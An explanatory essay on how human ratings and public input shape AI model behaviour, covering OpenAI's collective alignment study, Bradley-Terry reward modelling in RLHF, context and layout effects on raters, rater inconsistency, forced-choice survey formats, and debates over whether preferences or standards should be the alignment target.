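OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) gathered public input on the company's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best response is a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. Three responses were meant to cover a range of realistic views, and the fourth came from the model GPT-4o.

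A separate AI model ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is hard to interpret, partly because the ranking model had learned from data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that this probably influenced how the model read the Spec.

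OpenAI also acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. More prompts about honesty, where agreement was high, would have raised the 80%, and more about political content would probably have lowered it. There is no complete list of conversations to sample from, just as there is no complete list of AI uses for opinion polls to ask about. People judged each conversation on its own, so someone could approve of erotica without considering how a general rule would affect children.

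Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the proposals reflected what they had meant. This process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder of participation.

In 2026, public input is still one of several influences on the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company revises the Spec as it learns from users, new capabilities and public feedback, and mentions continued investment in methods like collective alignment.

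### How a choice becomes a reward

Ratings affect models more directly than survey answers do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score responses in a way that predicts these choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

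The usual way to get from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards, $r_A$ and $r_B$:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of $r_A - r_B$. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Developers see the choices and have to work backwards to the rewards. If a share $p$ of raters chooses A, the estimated difference is

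$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose raters are evenly split between a cautious answer to a medical question and a more direct one, so the estimated reward difference is 0. The developer then adds an example to the instructions, about a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice, and 60% of raters now choose the cautious answer. The estimated difference becomes $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. It would also be 0.41 if the raters had never seen the example but cared slightly more about caution, so the reward model can't distinguish a value from a context effect using the choices alone.

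Training can also magnify a small difference. Developers usually penalise the language model for straying from its earlier behaviour. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best policy multiplies the model's original odds of giving the cautious answer by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$. If raters prefer caution by 60% to 40% and $\lambda = 0.1$, even odds become about 58 to 1, so the model is cautious about 98% of the time.

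### What randomising can fix

The developer could show half of the raters the example of dangerous advice and the other half an example of an overly cautious chatbot withholding useful help. If the first example raises the share choosing the cautious answer to 60% and the second lowers it to 40%, the pooled result is 50:50 and the estimated difference returns to 0. If the second example has no effect, 55% of raters choose the cautious answer overall, and the estimated difference is still 0.20. Randomising spreads the contexts evenly among raters, but their effects cancel out only if the developer happens to have chosen contexts that shift answers equally in opposite directions.

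Even balanced contexts can make strong preferences look weaker. If 80% of raters would choose A without an example, 92% would choose it after an example that raises the reward difference by 1, and 60% after one that lowers it by 1. The pooled share is 76%, so the reward model underestimates how much people prefer A.

A developer who records which example each rater saw can estimate the effect of each one. Someone still has to decide which context, if any, is neutral. Randomising the examples also doesn't remove the influence of anything all the raters share, such as the choice of prompts or an instruction to pick the more "helpful" response.

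Showing items in random order has the same limits as in a poll. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that random order is also incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item for people to label by choosing the one expected to improve the model most.

### The same tweets on different screens

The layout of a screen can change the labels people give. In late 2022, Kern, Eckman and colleagues had 917 Americans label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023). They randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. All five groups saw the same definitions, examples and tweets.

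| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

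The share of tweets labeled as hate speech varied by almost 7 percentage points between versions of the task. That is a shift of 0.32 on the logistic scale, not much smaller than the 0.41 in the medical example. The single-screen version produced the fewest labels of each kind, perhaps because people ticked one box and moved on. People who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, used the second label less often than the group that started with that label, which suggests they were getting tired.

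Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The models' predictions differed, but less than the labels did. For hate speech, agreement between layouts ranged from .48 to .60 for the majority labels and from .75 to .84 for the models' predictions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each tweet had only three labels per layout, and training seems to have averaged out much of the noise in them. It would not remove the effect of a layout that made everybody less likely to report hate speech.

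Eckman and colleagues take this experiment as evidence that AI developers should borrow methods from survey research. Labelling involves much the same mental steps as answering a poll, and a very hateful post may make the next one look mild. Raters can also rely too much on the examples in their instructions, and a model trained on their labels may then look better in tests than it is.

Their advice includes testing instructions on a small group first, recording how long people spend on each screen, and publishing the full wording and examples. Some of these proposals are still hypotheses. Separate yes-or-no questions are also prone to acquiescence bias, so the higher numbers they produce aren't necessarily more accurate. But most of the proposals are cheap compared with training a large model, and nobody outside the company can check for context effects unless the instructions are published.

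### Are ratings preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers have spent too much effort on how to combine ratings and too little on whether the ratings reflect preferences. Some raters have a stable view, while others form one on the spot or have none and click something because they must. In one analysis, removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Removing raters at random would also change some verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, which random noise would not do.

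Answers that depend on context can still be useful for training. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference for A, and training on it can be reasonable. It is worse if the choice depends on which response appeared first, because the model then learns something that has nothing to do with the responses themselves. Repeating questions in different orders and wordings would help tell these cases apart. It would not reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, since each could answer consistently.

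In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected. They noticed the swap in only 9% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected response. This is weaker evidence against ratings than it sounds, because some of the explanations still fitted the original choice. People also saw just one response on the explanation page, so they may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, even if they had a reason for picking it.

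Wu's second finding matters more for developers, because those who check only a reward model's accuracy, the usual measure of its quality, could miss a serious problem. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels in a standard set of training data reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses. The damage was much greater when the swapped labels were all on close calls, which are presumably the choices that context changes most easily.

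How developers phrase the choice may also matter. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models don't treat "best" as simply the opposite of "worst". It suggests that always asking raters for the better response may leave reward models worse at telling bad responses apart, a drawback if the aim is to prevent harmful ones.

### When the options create the preference

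A choice between two responses also leaves out every other answer. The best-known dispute about this is over the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Tahaei and colleagues mention among the surveys meant to shape AI. Awad and colleagues asked millions of people whether a self-driving car in an unavoidable crash should spare, for example, a child or an elderly man. People tended to spare the young, among other preferences. Bigman and Gray replied that the format had created much of this apparent wish for unequal treatment, because people had to pick a victim and couldn't say that the car should ignore age. When they offered equal treatment as an option, most people chose it.

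Suppose 80% of people want the car to ignore age and 20% want it to spare the child. If a survey forces everyone to choose whom to spare, and 60% of the first group choose the child, the child gets $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$ of the votes. A car that followed the majority would then always spare the child, even though 80% of people wanted it to ignore age. The forced choice does show which way people lean when they have to decide, but that isn't the rule most of them would choose for the car.

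The same problem arises with chatbots. A rater who would like the model to ask a follow-up question can't say so if neither response asks one. OpenAI's participants could at least explain their rankings and write their own criteria.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, an even split between two responses always gives a reward difference of zero, whatever the reason for the split. Everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. People may also find the two impossible to compare, as when one is kinder and the other more honest. A developer might reasonably pick either response in the first case, offer users a setting in the second and leave the decision to the user in the third, but can't tell from the reward difference which case applies.

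### Should preferences be the target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that even perfectly measured preferences are a poor alignment target, because people construct them from their values and reasons, and the results vary with context and change over time. They would rather align an AI system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have everyone affected negotiate those standards.

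Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already works partly by teaching models a standard. A rater who picks the less harmful of two responses is applying a standard of harmlessness, not saying which one she would enjoy more, and the model learns that standard from her choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning rewards from such judgments for narrow tasks, but they doubt that the results carry over to an assistant that helps someone with everything for years.

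Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object to counting every rater equally. If most raters don't recognise a particular antisemitic trope, a model trained on their majority view will probably repeat it. They suggest giving more weight to the people a response could harm, or sometimes giving them a veto. For example, most users might enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the writers could reasonably refuse to allow it.

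Defenders of public input focus on who has the right to decide. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that alignment requires finding principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than the true moral theory. People may accept a rule they voted against if the process was fair. On this view, a flawed public process can be better than even a perfect document written by a few employees. Huang and colleagues call their work "highly imperfect" and hope that others will improve it.

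The two sides are closer than they may appear. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call Collective Constitutional AI a step in the right direction because it makes principles the target. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) likewise argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the choices of anonymous raters. A context effect is also easier to find in a constitution. Anyone can read the "least scary" principle and object to it, whereas an extra 0.41 for caution is hidden among millions of numbers.

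Asking people for standards doesn't avoid the problem of examples, because their view of what a good assistant would do may depend on whether they think of a secretary, a doctor or a search engine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right that people can give reasons for a standard and argue about it, which gives them a chance to notice an unhelpful example. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had little chance to do this, because they voted on statements and wrote new ones but didn't discuss them.

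The legitimacy argument also depends on measurement more than its defenders sometimes acknowledge. An equal vote is worth less if the organisers' examples largely determine what people vote for. Random errors that affect everyone's answers alike are easier to accept because they don't give anyone more power. But if seed statements or sample conversations sway the answers, the company gains power because it chooses them.

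Majority rule is another difficulty, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes. Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. Suppose 10% of people, spread evenly across both groups, reject a principle that everyone else supports. The principle scores $0.9^2 = 0.81$, well above the cut-off, so it goes into the constitution. If the principle would harm that 10%, a fair vote has still produced a rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let them veto.
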